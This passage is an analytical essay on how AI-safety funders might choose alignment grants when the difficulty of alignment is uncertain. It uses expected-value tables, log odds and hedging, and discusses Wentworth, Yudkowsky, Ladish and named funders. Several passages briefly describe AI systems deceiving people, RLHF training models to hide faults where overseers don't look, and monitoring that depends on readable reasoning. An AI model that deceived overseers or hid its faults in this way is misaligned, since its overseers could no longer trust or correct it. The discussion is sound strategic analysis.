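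According to *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Chris Olah's rule is to work just ahead of current techniques, on methods that others would not develop anyway. In 2023 Martin placed the techniques that companies were using on their best models between levels 2 and 3, with substantial research under way on levels 4 to 6. Working just ahead makes sense because later methods build on earlier ones. Scalable oversight, for instance, will probably use RLHF-trained models. Researchers can also test methods just ahead of current ones on real systems, whereas for some of the failures expected at higher levels they have to rely on toy models that may be unrepresentative. How fast the field moves up the levels also gives some idea of how hard the rest will be, although a single missing idea could stop progress without warning.

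Whether a funder should follow Olah's rule depends on where they think the difficulty lies. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* compares four views.

| Where the probability lies | Who tends to hold the view | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly on easy levels, with some chance of extreme difficulty | Many AI companies, judging by their public statements | Working just ahead, then moving on to harder levels |
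| Spread widely | Some companies and many safety organisations | Working just ahead, but with more attention to medium levels and less to methods like RLHF that already get heavy investment |
| Mostly on very hard or impossible levels | Many supporters of a pause | Skipping medium-level methods unless they prepare the way for harder ones |
| Two peaks, one easy and one very hard | Some alignment researchers | Theory for the very hard case, with work on methods like RLHF neutral or mildly useful |

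The last view is similar to Ines's. She gives no probability to worlds of intermediate difficulty, so she would see no sense in planning for them, but she could still choose between projects by how much they help in a hard world.

Engineers normally try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that if this works for alignment, humanity probably survives, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on worlds where it doesn't work. A sudden jump in AI ability or a deceptive system could make trial and error fail, but Wentworth thinks it could also fail in more ordinary ways. People may not know what to look for. For example, someone might ask an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, get one that works perfectly, and never think to ask whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb. The harm may also take decades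 to appear, as it did with leaded petrol.

This rule directs money toward work that wouldn't happen by default. Companies fix the faults they can see because faulty products are hard to sell. A funder therefore adds more by looking for faults that companies can't see. However, Wentworth's argument is about where the danger lies, and extra work there may do little to reduce it. For example, the danger is greatest in Omar's hard world, but 1% more alignment effort achieves almost nothing there.

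Most technical progress has come from trial and error, so work without it will probably be slower. Trial and error can also partly work, because researchers can often restate a problem so that they can test pieces of it, and they can learn from weaker systems even if they have only one chance with the first dangerous one. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?*, an essay from October 2025, examines whether people could start with an AI that mostly accepts correction and improve it step by step until it accepts correction fully. Its author still thinks an attempt to build a superintelligence of this kind would probably fail.

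### Choosing between three projects

Suppose Omar can fund one of three projects of equal cost. He still gives probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to the easy, middle and hard worlds. Project A develops better ways to audit models and helps only in the middle world. Project B pays for theory about how AI systems generalise from their training, which helps a little in the middle world and more in the hard one. Project C improves the training that removes visible misbehaviour, which helps most in the middle world but makes things worse in the hard one. None of the projects has any effect in the easy world.

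The table shows how many percentage points each project adds to the chance of survival.

| Project | Middle world | Hard world | Value if Omar plans only for the middle world | Value weighted by all three worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.100 |
| B | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0.10 | 0.085 |
| C | +0.30 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.090 |

Omar picks C if he plans as if the middle world were actual. But when he multiplies each effect by the probability of its world, C is worth 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.10, or 0.090 points, and A comes first with 0.100. In this example, planning only for the middle world gives him a tenth less expected value than he could have had.

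The best choice depends on how likely the hard world is compared with the middle one. C is best if the hard world is less than half as likely, B is best if it is more likely, and A is best in between, where Omar's estimates fall. He doesn't need to know the probability of the easy world, since none of the projects makes a difference there.

A funder who works just ahead of current techniques would probably also choose C, because it extends training methods that companies already use. One who aims at worlds where trial and error fails would lean toward B. A funder who split the money in proportion to the probabilities would give four-sevenths to a project for the middle world and three-sevenths to B. With A as the middle project, this split would add about 0.094 points. That is less than giving all the money to A would add, assuming the last dollar given to A does as much good as the first.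 If A's returns fell quickly, the split could be better.

### Research that backfires

A project like C could exist because a method too weak to align a powerful system can still make it look aligned. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* adds that methods such as RLHF make systems more useful and easier to sell, which speeds up progress in capabilities. In a hard world, a company with such a method might release a dangerous system sooner and see fewer warning signs.

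Wentworth compares RLHF to a software executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers learn to make the software fail silently. He argues that RLHF trains a model on whether its behaviour looks good to people, which removes some faults but also favours faults in places people tend to overlook. He calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among alignment methods for this reason, and thinks the problem arises even with fairly weak models. A textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, also warns that RLHF may create an illusion of alignment and make deception harder to spot.

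Anthropic, by contrast, counts the development of RLHF as real safety research. Its later work on constitutional AI depended on RLHF, and models that are more honest and accept correction are better assistants for alignment researchers. The company also hopes that developers will invest more in safety if safety work makes their products more valuable.

Much of this dispute depends on how hard people think alignment is. Martin sums up a common attitude as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities". He thinks admitting uncertainty about difficulty weakens the case against research like constitutional AI, because such research helps in some worlds even if it does harm in others. In Omar's case, project C would be worse than funding nothing only if it lowered the chance of survival in the hard world by more than 0.40 points, instead of 0.10.

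A project that backfires also does the most damage in worlds that are hard but not hopeless. Omar's hard world has only a 2% chance of survival, so a bad project can't lower that much. The chance is much higher in the harder part of the middle band, so a bad project can do more harm there, and treating the band as a single world hides this. If levels 4 and 7 were equally likely, a project that added 0.80 points at level 4 and subtracted 0.20 at level 7 would have the same average as C. A funder who thought level 7 was more than four times as likely as level 4 should reject it.

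If companies will perfect an inadequate method anyway, a grant only makes it arrive sooner, which limits both the harm and the benefit of the grant. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* suggests that more work on such a method could mainly hide failures, but makes an exception for methods that researchers have to master before they can develop better ones. A funder could therefore ask applicants which later work needs their method, and what people could observe if it failed.

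### Work that is useful in more than one world

Anthropic describes its research as a "portfolio approach". It aims to improve things significantly in intermediate scenarios, raise the alarm in pessimistic ones and still be useful in optimistic ones. The same research can have different uses in different scenarios, so each scenario doesn't need a separate project.

Anthropic divides its alignment work into two parts. "Alignment capabilities" research develops methods for making AI systems safer, and "alignment science" tests how well those methods work and whether they will still work on more capable systems. Anthropic compares the two to a blue team that builds defences and a red team that attacks those defences. If alignment is fairly easy, new methods may be the most valuable output, and testing shows that the resulting systems are safe. If it is harder, people depend more on testing to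 find flaws in the methods. If it is nearly impossible, the methods fail, and careful records of their failure provide the case for stopping AI development.

Testing is therefore less likely than new training methods to resemble project C. It may help in both the middle and hard worlds, provided people act on bad results. But it can backfire if a system passes a weak test and its developers become overconfident.

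Carlsmith recommends improving civilisation's competence at the margin, in whatever ways have the highest expected value. He distinguishes this from trying to guarantee safety whatever the technical facts are, which may be very difficult and a poor use of the next dollar. His approach is close to weighting by worlds, because it counts a project's effects in every world without requiring the project to work in all of them. Carlsmith also considers it "disturbingly plausible" that alignment is extremely hard, and objects to strategies that amount to "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die".

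His model has three "security factors" that a project might improve. Safety progress increases the range of systems that a developer can build safely, risk evaluation shows where that range ends, and capability restraint keeps the developer from going past it. Safety progress is less useful if the developer can't tell which systems are safe to build, so a funder should consider which factor is weakest as well as how hard alignment is.

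For example, Omar's project A mostly improves risk evaluation. Its value depends on capability restraint, because an audit changes nothing if the developer releases a system that failed it.

### Finding out how hard the problem is

Omar could choose better if he knew which world he was in. He would fund C in the middle world and B in the hard one, while in the easy world his choice would make no difference. If he could find out before choosing, he could expect to gain 0.4 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.15, or 0.165 points, compared with 0.100 from funding A without knowing. If he had money for ten projects with constant returns, he could spend a tenth of it on finding out and still expect about 1.49 points instead of 1.00. If the world turned out to be easy, he could also move the rest of the money to protection against misuse.

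Real research won't give a certain answer. Suppose a study can tell the middle and hard worlds apart 80% of the time. Omar's expected gain per project then rises to 0.134 points, about half the increase that certainty would bring. At 60% accuracy, it rises only to 0.103. A study that was right 55% of the time would be worth nothing to him, because he would fund A whatever it found. Before paying for research on difficulty, a funder should therefore check that some possible result would change their next grants.

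Research into how hard alignment is might be easier than solving alignment, even if alignment is hard. Many of the reasons for expecting trouble, such as deception or failure to generalise, should have some counterpart in small models. People who disagree about difficulty could turn their intuitions into different predictions about those models and test them. They could also try to produce a system that is deceptive or resists training. If alignment is extremely hard, clear failures might be easier to demonstrate.

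This approach differs from checking whether a particular safety method works on current models, since the method may still fail on more capable ones. Anthropic thinks that once models pass even very hard tests, telling the worlds where alignment is easiest from those where it is hardest will be nearly impossible with other approaches but "merely very difficult" with interpretability. If so, interpretability could be worth funding to measure how hard alignment is, even in worlds where it never becomes part of a complete solution.

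Evidence about difficulty could also convince governments and other funders to give more, even if it isn't bad news. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that clear evidence of an Apollo-sized problem would justify far more funding. The Apollo programme cost roughly $200 billion in today's money, more than 100 times what the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give in 2026.

Funders also learn from projects that fail, although a failure can be hard to interpret. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a person who can think of new approaches with a little effort and divides their time among the ones they have. The person can't tell at first which approaches are sound and which are flawed. A flawed approach never works, while a sound one eventually does, and tends to do so sooner if the problem is easy. So when an approach has produced nothing, it may be flawed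 or the problem may be hard.

A solver who knows how hard the problem is should give each approach a fixed amount of time and then abandon it for good. Wu proves that if they don't know, they should return to old approaches. They should work on the first for a while, give the second the same amount of time, and then divide their effort between the two before starting a third. The more approaches they have already tried, the more work each one should get before they start another.

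In one of Wu's examples, every approach has a 75% chance of being sound, and the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard. Sound approaches work twice as fast on the easy problem. If the first approach hasn't worked after 1.06 units of time, the solver switches to a second. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is hard is now 60%, and the chance that the first approach is sound is 41%. After the second approach has failed for equally long, the chance that the problem is hard rises to 69%, and the chance that the first approach is sound rises to 43%, because difficulty now explains more of its failure. The solver has also become less hopeful about new approaches, so it makes sense to return to the old ones for a time.

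For alignment, this is a reason not to write off an old research programme just because it produced no solution. MIRI judged in 2020 that its 2017 programme had largely failed. If other approaches also fail, the programme is somewhat more likely to have been a good idea applied to a hard problem. A funder might therefore pay to keep its results and some of its expertise available. In Wu's model, people should keep starting new approaches forever if a hard problem is only slow to solve, but should stop after a limited number if a hard problem is impossible to solve.

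Wu also finds that an entrepreneur who shares the reward for success with an investor sticks with each approach for too long. The best contract sometimes tolerates or even rewards early failure. Grants don't usually pay researchers a share of the reward, but a funder can still let them change direction without losing their funding. The model also fits alignment less well because its solver recognises success immediately and a flawed approach wastes only time and effort, whereas a flawed alignment method could pass for a success and do harm.

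### What funders say about their choices

In announcements of their recent funding for alignment or AI safety, Coefficient Giving, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly describe what the field lacks, when powerful AI might arrive and who evaluates the applications. In these announcements, none of them says how difficult it thinks alignment is or divides its budget by level of difficulty.

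Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous alignment research. It also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. These grants could be particularly useful if alignment needs theory, while its support for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, seems better suited to somewhat easier worlds. This is an inference from the projects, since Coefficient doesn't explain its grants this way.

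Coefficient Giving's call for new organisations, Project Tailwind, puts more weight on gaps. *About Project Tailwind* refers to "critical, basic problems that no one owns", and *Build something important* lists initiatives that Coefficient's grantmakers want more work on. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* warns founders that experts in the field disagree about fundamentals. Coefficient justified its technical grants in similarly general terms when it was still called Open Philanthropy. *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) says that people should prepare for the risk of misaligned AI systems, which is a good reason to act in almost any world except the easiest.

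Coefficient is more explicit about timing. One team plans for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, and the others hedge across different dates. *A model I use when making plans to reduce AI x-risk*, a 2018 post, makes a similar argument for giving early dates extra weight. It recommends plans that work if AI comes soon, because others will have had less time to do the work and people have a better idea of what will be useful. Its author admits that the paper behind this argument recommends a mix of strategies for different dates. A commenter asked why anyone should concentrate on very short timelines if alignment is hard and only a full solution has much value. A project can be well timed for an early arrival of AI and still have no chance of finishing, so a funder has to consider timing and difficulty together.

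According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, its Alignment Project funds work to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they try to, and work to produce systems that don't try. The first kind could be useful when alignment has partly failed. The topics range roughly from theoretical to empirical, and researchers can propose projects outside the list. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community "currently underrates". This approach comes closest to spreading work across possibilities and filling gaps, though the institute doesn't assign probabilities to those possibilities. Cummings (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*, reports that the first round supported projects in eight countries.

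A changing group of evaluators advises the Survival and Flourishing Fund's funder, Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names nine of that year's twelve evaluators. They included Nate Soares of MIRI, who thinks humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its present level of ability, and people in separate groups concerned with fairness and freedom. That round allocated about $34 million, including about $29 million for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

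For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million and warned applicants that new evaluators might have different opinions of their work. A panel with varied views may cover more worlds than a single grantmaker would, but the range of views depends on who is invited that year. The panel could also still fund harmful projects, because an evaluator who thinks a hard world very unlikely may support a project like C without counting the harm it would do there. If a colleague who expects a hard world gets equal funding for B, two-thirds of B's benefit in that world will only offset the harm from C.

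## How planning for favourable worlds can mislead

An evaluator who ignores the harm that project C does in a hard world leaves one possibility out of one calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky complains that people who plan this way rarely stop at one such omission. On 1 April 2022 he published an essay announcing that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity". The announcement was a joke, but he did think that no existing approach to alignment would work and that humanity's chance of survival was close to zero. Much of the essay warns readers against choosing a world in which their own plan succeeds and then acting as if they lived there.

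The reasoning he attacks closely resembles the four steps. The inventor of a clever scheme for saving the world reasons that if the scheme can't work, everyone will die whatever the inventor does, so the inventor may as well assume that it can.

### One assumption after another

Yudkowsky calls an assumption of this kind a "comfortable improbability". He mainly objects that people keep adding more. Each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they say they are doomed if it is true, so they had better assume it isn't.

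A funder might begin by assuming that alignment is of intermediate difficulty, because alignment grants achieve little otherwise. A promising project needs six years, so the funder assumes that powerful AI is at least that far off. The results will matter only if developers use them, so the funder assumes they will. If each assumption has a 30% chance of being true and the three are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. Each assumption seemed as reasonable as the first, but the funder now has a plan for a world that is almost certainly not the actual one.

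Real assumptions are seldom independent. Favourable conditions may tend to occur together. If the first of three assumptions has a 30% chance of holding, and the second and third each have a 60% chance once the earlier ones hold, there is a 10.8% chance that all three hold. Assumptions can also make each other less likely, since a harder problem takes longer to solve. If the second and third chances are 20% instead, the combined chance is only 1.2%. Even seven independent assumptions that each have a 90% chance of holding are less than 50% likely to all hold.

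Forgetting assumptions can change which project looks best. For example, a modest project might add 0.10 percentage points to the chance of survival whenever alignment is of intermediate difficulty, while an ambitious one adds 0.50 points but only if the second and third assumptions also hold. If the funder takes all three assumptions for granted, the ambitious project looks five times as good. But if the second and third each have a 30% chance of holding, the ambitious project adds only 0.045 points on average, less than half of what the modest project adds. The first assumption doesn't affect the comparison because both projects depend on it.

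Yudkowsky allows even less. He writes that if there were a sound argument for staking everything on something improbable, a person could use it only once, and that people who reason this way usually don't keep track of how many times they have done so.

Yudkowsky also disputes how humanity would survive against terrible odds. He expects that people would have kept planning for the situation they believed they were in, until something turned out to be easier than anyone had thought and they had the resources and judgement to use it. Some surprise of this kind is much more likely than the particular one that a given plan needs. If ten different surprises could each rescue the situation, and each has a 1% chance, a project that fits only one of them has a 1% chance of mattering. A general capability that helps with any of them has a nearly 10% chance, so it would be the better grant even if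 it were only a fifth as useful each time. In late 2021, Yudkowsky wanted a team of trusted people who could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. He had only a few ideas for what they should try, and he called those ideas stupid.

He also criticises the schemes themselves. He compares alignment to building rockets, where mistaken designs tend to explode rather than fly further than planned, and he thinks that a scheme which seems to have a 40% chance of working in such a field really has no chance. This is too strong as a general rule, and he supports it with analogies rather than a record of past predictions. But if applicants overrate their projects even moderately, 2.7% is too high an estimate. He adds that desperate schemes often do damage, because their inventors answer every criticism by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise.

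Yudkowsky agrees that effort matters most when the outcome is open. He says he worked hardest, and partly burned himself out, when he thought humanity's chance of survival was around 50%, because the success curve is steeper there. But he rejects pretending that the chance is still 50% after concluding that it isn't. Ines would be pretending if she chose alignment grants for the middle world, since she gives it no probability, but Omar isn't, because he gives it 40%.

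### Playing to your outs

Ladish accepted most of Yudkowsky's advice but found the slogan depressing because it reminded him of terminally ill patients making peace with death. His reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), takes a different slogan from the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. A player who is far behind usually loses if they try to limit the damage. A good player works out which draws, called "outs", could still win the game, and plans for one of them to come up, however unlikely.

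This sounds a lot like the reasoning that Yudkowsky condemns, and Ladish admits that people could take it that way. In response, he distinguishes comfortable improbabilities from "things that have to work in order to avoid extinction". Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right. Ladish thinks it is legitimate to work on one of them, even if the others are unlikely to happen in time.

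The distinction is a good one because it separates assumptions by which worlds they exclude. Humanity can't survive if people launch a superintelligence that would kill everyone, so a planner who assumes this won't happen is ignoring only worlds that are lost anyway. By contrast, a funder of monitoring research might assume that AI models will keep writing out their reasoning in readable form. That would be convenient, but humanity could survive without it, so the funder would be ignoring worlds that some other project might have saved.

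Humanity can survive even if alignment is not of intermediate difficulty, but alignment grants would then lose most of their effect. A funder can therefore assume intermediate difficulty without harm when ranking alignment projects that would do nothing at other difficulty levels, but would be mistaken to assume it when forecasting how AI will go.

A necessary condition for survival is also not always worth funding. If survival requires three independent conditions, each with a 30% chance of being met, a grant that raises one of them to 40% adds 0.9 percentage points to the chance of survival. If the other two have only a 3% chance each, the same grant adds less than 0.01 percentage points.

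Several people who commented on Ladish's essay thought the card game was a poor guide. A *Magic* player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all of humanity's outs, or ways it might survive. One commenter wanted readers to imagine somebody screaming "YOU DO NOT KNOW ALL YOUR OUTS" at them until it sank in. The worry is that people playing to the outs they can think of will spoil others they haven't noticed. Another commenter noted that one possible out is that the next few turns go better than expected. In that case, a player usually does better with ordinary, sensible moves than with a gamble meant for desperate positions.

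MIRI's history supports the first objection. In April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody would listen to the warnings in the end, and that if DeepMind and Anthropic held back, another company would destroy the world perhaps a year later. People listened more than expected, which is partly why MIRI later turned to policy work. A funder who used the 2022 essay to list the ways disaster might still be avoided would probably have left out people heeding the warnings.

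Ladish replied that finding outs is hard whatever slogan people use. He knew of none himself and was working on things an out might require. This is more cautious than a card player's approach and, in practice, close to Yudkowsky's advice to build general capabilities.

One commenter also expected that 100 people with no shared leadership, each planning for a different favourable world, would end up working at cross-purposes. Current plans already differ in ways that could cause this. Leike hopes to hand alignment research to AI models that are as good at it as people are. *FAQ*, an August 2026 essay, instead proposes using genetic technology to let parents have far more intelligent children, who might later find a solution. It predicts that nobody will solve alignment quickly and makes a pause in AI development a top priority. The children would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, so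 progress toward Leike's automated researchers could use up the time they need, while a long pause could delay Leike's plan.

The same essay also criticises the opposite problem, in which everyone picks the same out. If each funder decides that one area matters most and nobody checks what the others have already funded, the second-best area gets almost nothing. The essay illustrates this with a choice between being the 3,000th person working on AI safety and being the third trying to speed up the enhancement of human intelligence. This is a fair point about neglectedness, but being third is an advantage only if the work can succeed.

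Games also differ from life in what a win is worth. In a card game, the worst win is better than the best loss, so a player should sacrifice anything else in the game for a slightly better chance of winning. In life, even the action that offers the best remaining chance of success may not be worth taking. A commenter pointed out that a drastic or expensive action might be justified if it improves humanity's chances by 2%, but not if it improves them by 0.02%.

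### Counting progress in log odds

Yudkowsky's remedy is to change the goal. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* summarises his reasoning. People who care about survival but see no decent chance of it often do nothing. They can stay motivated by deciding that the chance is better than it looks, or by adopting a goal they can still make progress on. A false belief distorts other beliefs, because people draw inferences from it, so a substitute goal should distort their decisions less.

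The substitute goal is to raise the log odds of survival, which Yudkowsky calls "dignity". If p is the probability of survival, the log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p). In base 2 they are measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the odds. An extra bit raises a 1% chance of survival to just under 2%, and a 50% chance to about 67%. Both gains count as one bit, although the second is about 17 times as large in percentage points.

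Measured in log odds, the preference for middle worlds disappears. On the S-shaped curve used earlier, the natural log odds of survival are k·ln(E/M), so 1% more effort adds the same amount whether the world is easy, middling or hard. Ruth, Omar and Ines would all give their grant the same score, although it raises the chance of survival far more on Ruth's beliefs than on Ines's. Ordinary expected value gives a pessimist a reason to favour work that would pay off if the odds are closer to even than the pessimist believes, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noticed that log odds remove that reason.

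This mistake could be expensive for a funder. Suppose Omar can raise effort by 2% in the hard world only, or by 1% in the middle world only. Weighted by his probabilities, the first grant adds 0.006 to the log odds and the second adds 0.004, so he would choose the first. But the first adds about 0.012 points to the actual chance of survival, while the second adds 0.100.

Another commenter showed that log odds are inconsistent as a final goal. A lottery with even odds of a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival is better than a sure 0.5% chance, because its overall chance of survival is 0.55%. But if someone averages the log odds of the two possible results, the lottery is equivalent to a sure chance of only 0.32%, so the sure 0.5% ranks higher. The ranking therefore depends on whether the log odds are calculated before or after the draw.

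This would also give people a reason to avoid learning things. Suppose someone's chance of survival is 0.55%, and a free test would reveal whether it is really 0.1% or 1%. The test doesn't change the chance of survival, and the result might help them choose what to do next. But it lowers the average log odds by about 0.8 bits, so a strict maximiser of log odds with no immediate use for the result would refuse the test. That would be a bad habit in a funder, since finding out how hard alignment is could be among the best uses of the money.

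Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short run, and that in the long run people should play for the actual probability of survival. He compared this to gambling with a limited bankroll. A gambler who expects many more bets shouldn't accept a 51% chance of doubling everything against a 49% chance of ruin, even though that bet gains money on average, because betting a fraction each time leaves something to build on. Similarly, while the chance of survival is tiny and more opportunities to improve it are coming, people should collect improvements that multiply together. He added that the guide applies only until humanity is out of the "basement" of the success curve.

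Yudkowsky's condition about later opportunities is essential. If ten projects each double the odds, starting from a 1% chance, the final chance is about 91%. With only nine, it is about 84%. Each project is therefore worth more than seven percentage points, although the first seemed to add only one when it happened. But if the other nine never happen, the first is worth only that one point. He expected only a handful of such projects before everyone died.

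The commenter who had raised the lottery objected that a person who expects the odds to keep improving should already believe that survival is likely. In the example, 1% can only be the chance if nobody does anything more, and someone who is confident that the ten projects will happen should say 91%. The commenter still thought log odds could be a useful rule of thumb, just as some computer programs solve puzzles by steadily reducing the number of broken rules, even though a solution that breaks one rule is worth no more than one that breaks ten.

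A funder who has already estimated default effort, including what others will do later, has less need to measure progress in log odds, because they can use that estimate to work out how much a grant adds to the final chance of survival. Log odds are more useful to someone who can't estimate what will follow, or who needs a reason to keep working when no project seems to raise the chance above zero.

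Log odds aren't the only way to rescale the risk. In *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2020), Howes looked for a scale on which equal steps would deserve equal spending, but didn't claim that log odds provide one. He showed that plain percentage points can mislead when a risk returns every year. Permanently halving an annual extinction risk of 50% adds two years to humanity's expected survival, while halving a risk of 1% adds 100 years. For a danger humanity faces only once, such as the first launch of a superintelligence, the plain probability of survival is the more natural measure.

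### How the assumption spreads through a funder's work

Funders rarely invent schemes of their own, but planning inside an assumed world can affect them in other ways, such as by distorting their forecasts. Omar has good reason to picture a middle world when he compares audit methods. After a year of meetings about that world, he may start to assume it even for questions where the other worlds matter. He might report that project A will add 0.25 points to the chance of survival, when his own probabilities give 0.10. Other donors who read his report won't know that the larger figure depends on an assumption.

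Treating the middle world as certain also stops Omar from learning. If a new model passes a safety test that models in a hard world would usually fail, he should lower his probability for the hard world, by half in the earlier example. But if he is already certain of the middle world, he will remain certain under Bayes' rule whatever the test result. He would then keep funding the same band even after the evidence favoured another.

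A funder can also define intermediate difficulty around the work it already funds. This is easy to do because funders naturally think their own grants could change the outcome. A funder that has spent years supporting interpretability may conclude that the most likely worlds are those in which interpretability determines the outcome. Its definition then seems to justify its grants, even though the definition was based on them.

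One reader of Yudkowsky's essay described a person who devotes their life to building a time machine because success would be so valuable, and who can't bear to give up as the evidence against it grows. A funder with a large portfolio and staff hired to manage it faces a milder form of the same pressure. Pessimism can also be convenient, because somebody who enjoys theory and dislikes talking to regulators may prefer to believe that only a brilliant new idea can save the world.

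Such a band is hard to tell from one based on expertise, since a funder who has chosen well will also find that its grants fit its beliefs. But default effort has grown quickly, so a band that hasn't moved in several years is suspicious. Before reading any applications, funders could write down which worlds they are aiming at and what evidence would lead them to end a programme. They could also ask people who don't depend on their money to place the band.

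### Testing a grant against the other worlds

A funder can keep the advantages of planning for one kind of world by returning to the full calculation before approving the grant:

value of the grant = P × (effect if the assumptions hold) + (1 − P) × (average effect if they don't)

P is the probability that all the grant's assumptions are true. The funder should estimate the probability of each assumption given that the earlier ones are true, which accounts for any dependence between them. The effects are changes in the probability of a good outcome.

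*FAQ* applies the first half of this calculation to a long shot, genetic enhancement. In response to the common objection that powerful AI will arrive too soon for enhancement to help, the essay argues against confidence in early dates, but it doesn't assume a late one. It supposes that such AI has a 5% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't already, and calculates the benefit of making the world safe in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit is the chance that AI arrives between those dates, which is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, it is still about 1 point.

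These figures include the unfavourable dates, but they assume that the plan makes the world safe once it is complete and that somebody can bring it forward by ten years. With a 5% annual chance, a programme that brings the plan forward by one year and has an even chance of making the world safe is worth about 0.2 points. The essay also openly leaves out the ways in which more intelligent people could increase the risk from AI, so a funder would have to estimate that added risk and include it in the calculation.

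A grant's effect outside the worlds it is meant for matters most when P, the probability of those worlds, is small. Suppose a grant relies on the three assumptions, each 30% likely, and would add 5 percentage points to the chance of survival if all of them held. With a 2.7% chance of that, the expected benefit is 0.135 points. If the grant does nothing in other worlds, it could still be worth funding. But those worlds have a combined probability of 97.3%, so an average loss of only 0.14 points in them, one thirty-sixth of the gain, would cancel the benefit. With Omar's 40%, a project that backfires outside the middle band, as some training methods might, would lose its expected benefit only if the harm there were at least two-thirds as large as the gain.

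## Whether concentrating on middle worlds conflicts with hedging

Some funders are uneasy about a grant that does nearly all its good in one kind of world, even if it does no harm in the others, because their money will have achieved almost nothing if alignment turns out to be easy or hopeless. They may want to spend part of the budget on something that would help in those other worlds. Whether this makes sense depends on their reasons.

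### What counts as a hedge

Hedging means giving up some expected good to make the result less bad in worlds where the main bet fails. A homeowner hedges by buying fire insurance, which on average costs more than it pays out. *Diversification Preferences and Risk Attitudes* (2026) distinguishes hedging, which combines risks that move in opposite directions, from pooling similar risks.

Funders also spread money because returns diminish. Suppose the first million dollars given to alignment research does 120 units of good, the second 105 and the third 90, while every million given to another cause does 100. A funder with three million who wants the most expected good should give two million to alignment research and one million to the other cause. That split does 325 units of good, compared with 315 if all the money goes to alignment research, so the funder sacrifices no expected good by choosing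 what looks like a hedge.

Tomasik (2013) gives a similar reason for two altruists to join different startups. If each startup has a 3% chance of making $10 million for an altruist who joins, and money beyond the first $10 million is worth much less, joining different startups roughly doubles the chance that at least one altruist makes $10 million. The same could be true of alignment research. If either of two unrelated methods would be enough, and each has a 3% chance of working, a funder who supports both has a 5.9% chance of at least one success. Tomasik also recommends trying several projects to learn which deserve more money.

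Buchak (2023) argues in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* that donors who maximise expected good may also have reason to split their money if one charity makes another more effective, as when one diagnoses a disease and the other treats it. Without such a reason, they should give everything to the best option.

### Which grants cover which worlds

Omar gives probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30% to the easy, middle and hard worlds, and is comparing three grants of equal cost. The first funds alignment research and raises total effort by 1%. The second funds a cause whose benefits come decades later, such as early schooling, so it does good only if humanity survives. The third funds a cause with immediate benefits, such as pain relief for people who are ill this year. To keep hedging separate from the question of which cause is best, suppose each grant does 100 units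 of expected good.

| Grant | Easy world | Middle world | Hard world | Expected good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 18 | 224 | 18 | 100 |
| Benefits decades later | 196 | 100 | 4 | 100 |
| Benefits at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Each figure is an average within its world. The 224 units for alignment research, for example, represent a 0.25 percentage point rise in the chance of survival.

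Only the cause with immediate benefits covers both the easy and hard ends. The cause with delayed benefits covers the easy end, where it does 11 times as much good as alignment research, but not the hard end. If Omar splits his money equally between alignment research and the cause with delayed benefits, he does 107 units of good in the easy world but only 11 in the hard one, where alignment research alone would do more. If he splits it equally between alignment research and the cause with immediate benefits, he does 59 units in either world.

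Many real causes have both immediate and later benefits. Malaria nets prevent illness now, but most of the value of saving a young child's life lies in the decades that follow.

Hedging doesn't reduce the expected good Omar does in this table, because the three grants have the same expected value. If alignment research were 20% more effective, giving half the money to immediate benefits would lower the expected good from 120 units to 110 and raise the good done at either end from 21 to about 60. A funder who maximises expected good would refuse that trade, but one who wants to hedge might accept it.

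A funder who set the whole budget as if the middle world were the real one would never hedge, because they would look only at the middle column, where alignment research wins by 224 to 100. But concentrating on middle worlds doesn't conflict with hedging if the funder divides the budget using all three columns, and then uses the middle column to choose between alignment projects. A safety budget can also include some hedging, since protection against misuse and a campaign for a halt cover the easy and hard worlds.

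Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization* describes three kinds of risk aversion that might make someone want to hedge: aversion to the worst states of the world, to doing no good, and to acting on unknown probabilities. They have different implications for alignment grants.

### Aversion to bad outcomes

Someone who maximises expected value weights each outcome by its probability. Buchak thinks a rational person may give worse outcomes more weight than that. Consider a trip to the beach that is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. The trip is certain to be worth at least 2, with an 80% chance of 1 more and a 40% chance of a further 3, so its expected value is 4. A cautious person might square those two probabilities, counting the 80% as 64% and the 40% as 16%, and so value the trip at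 3.12.

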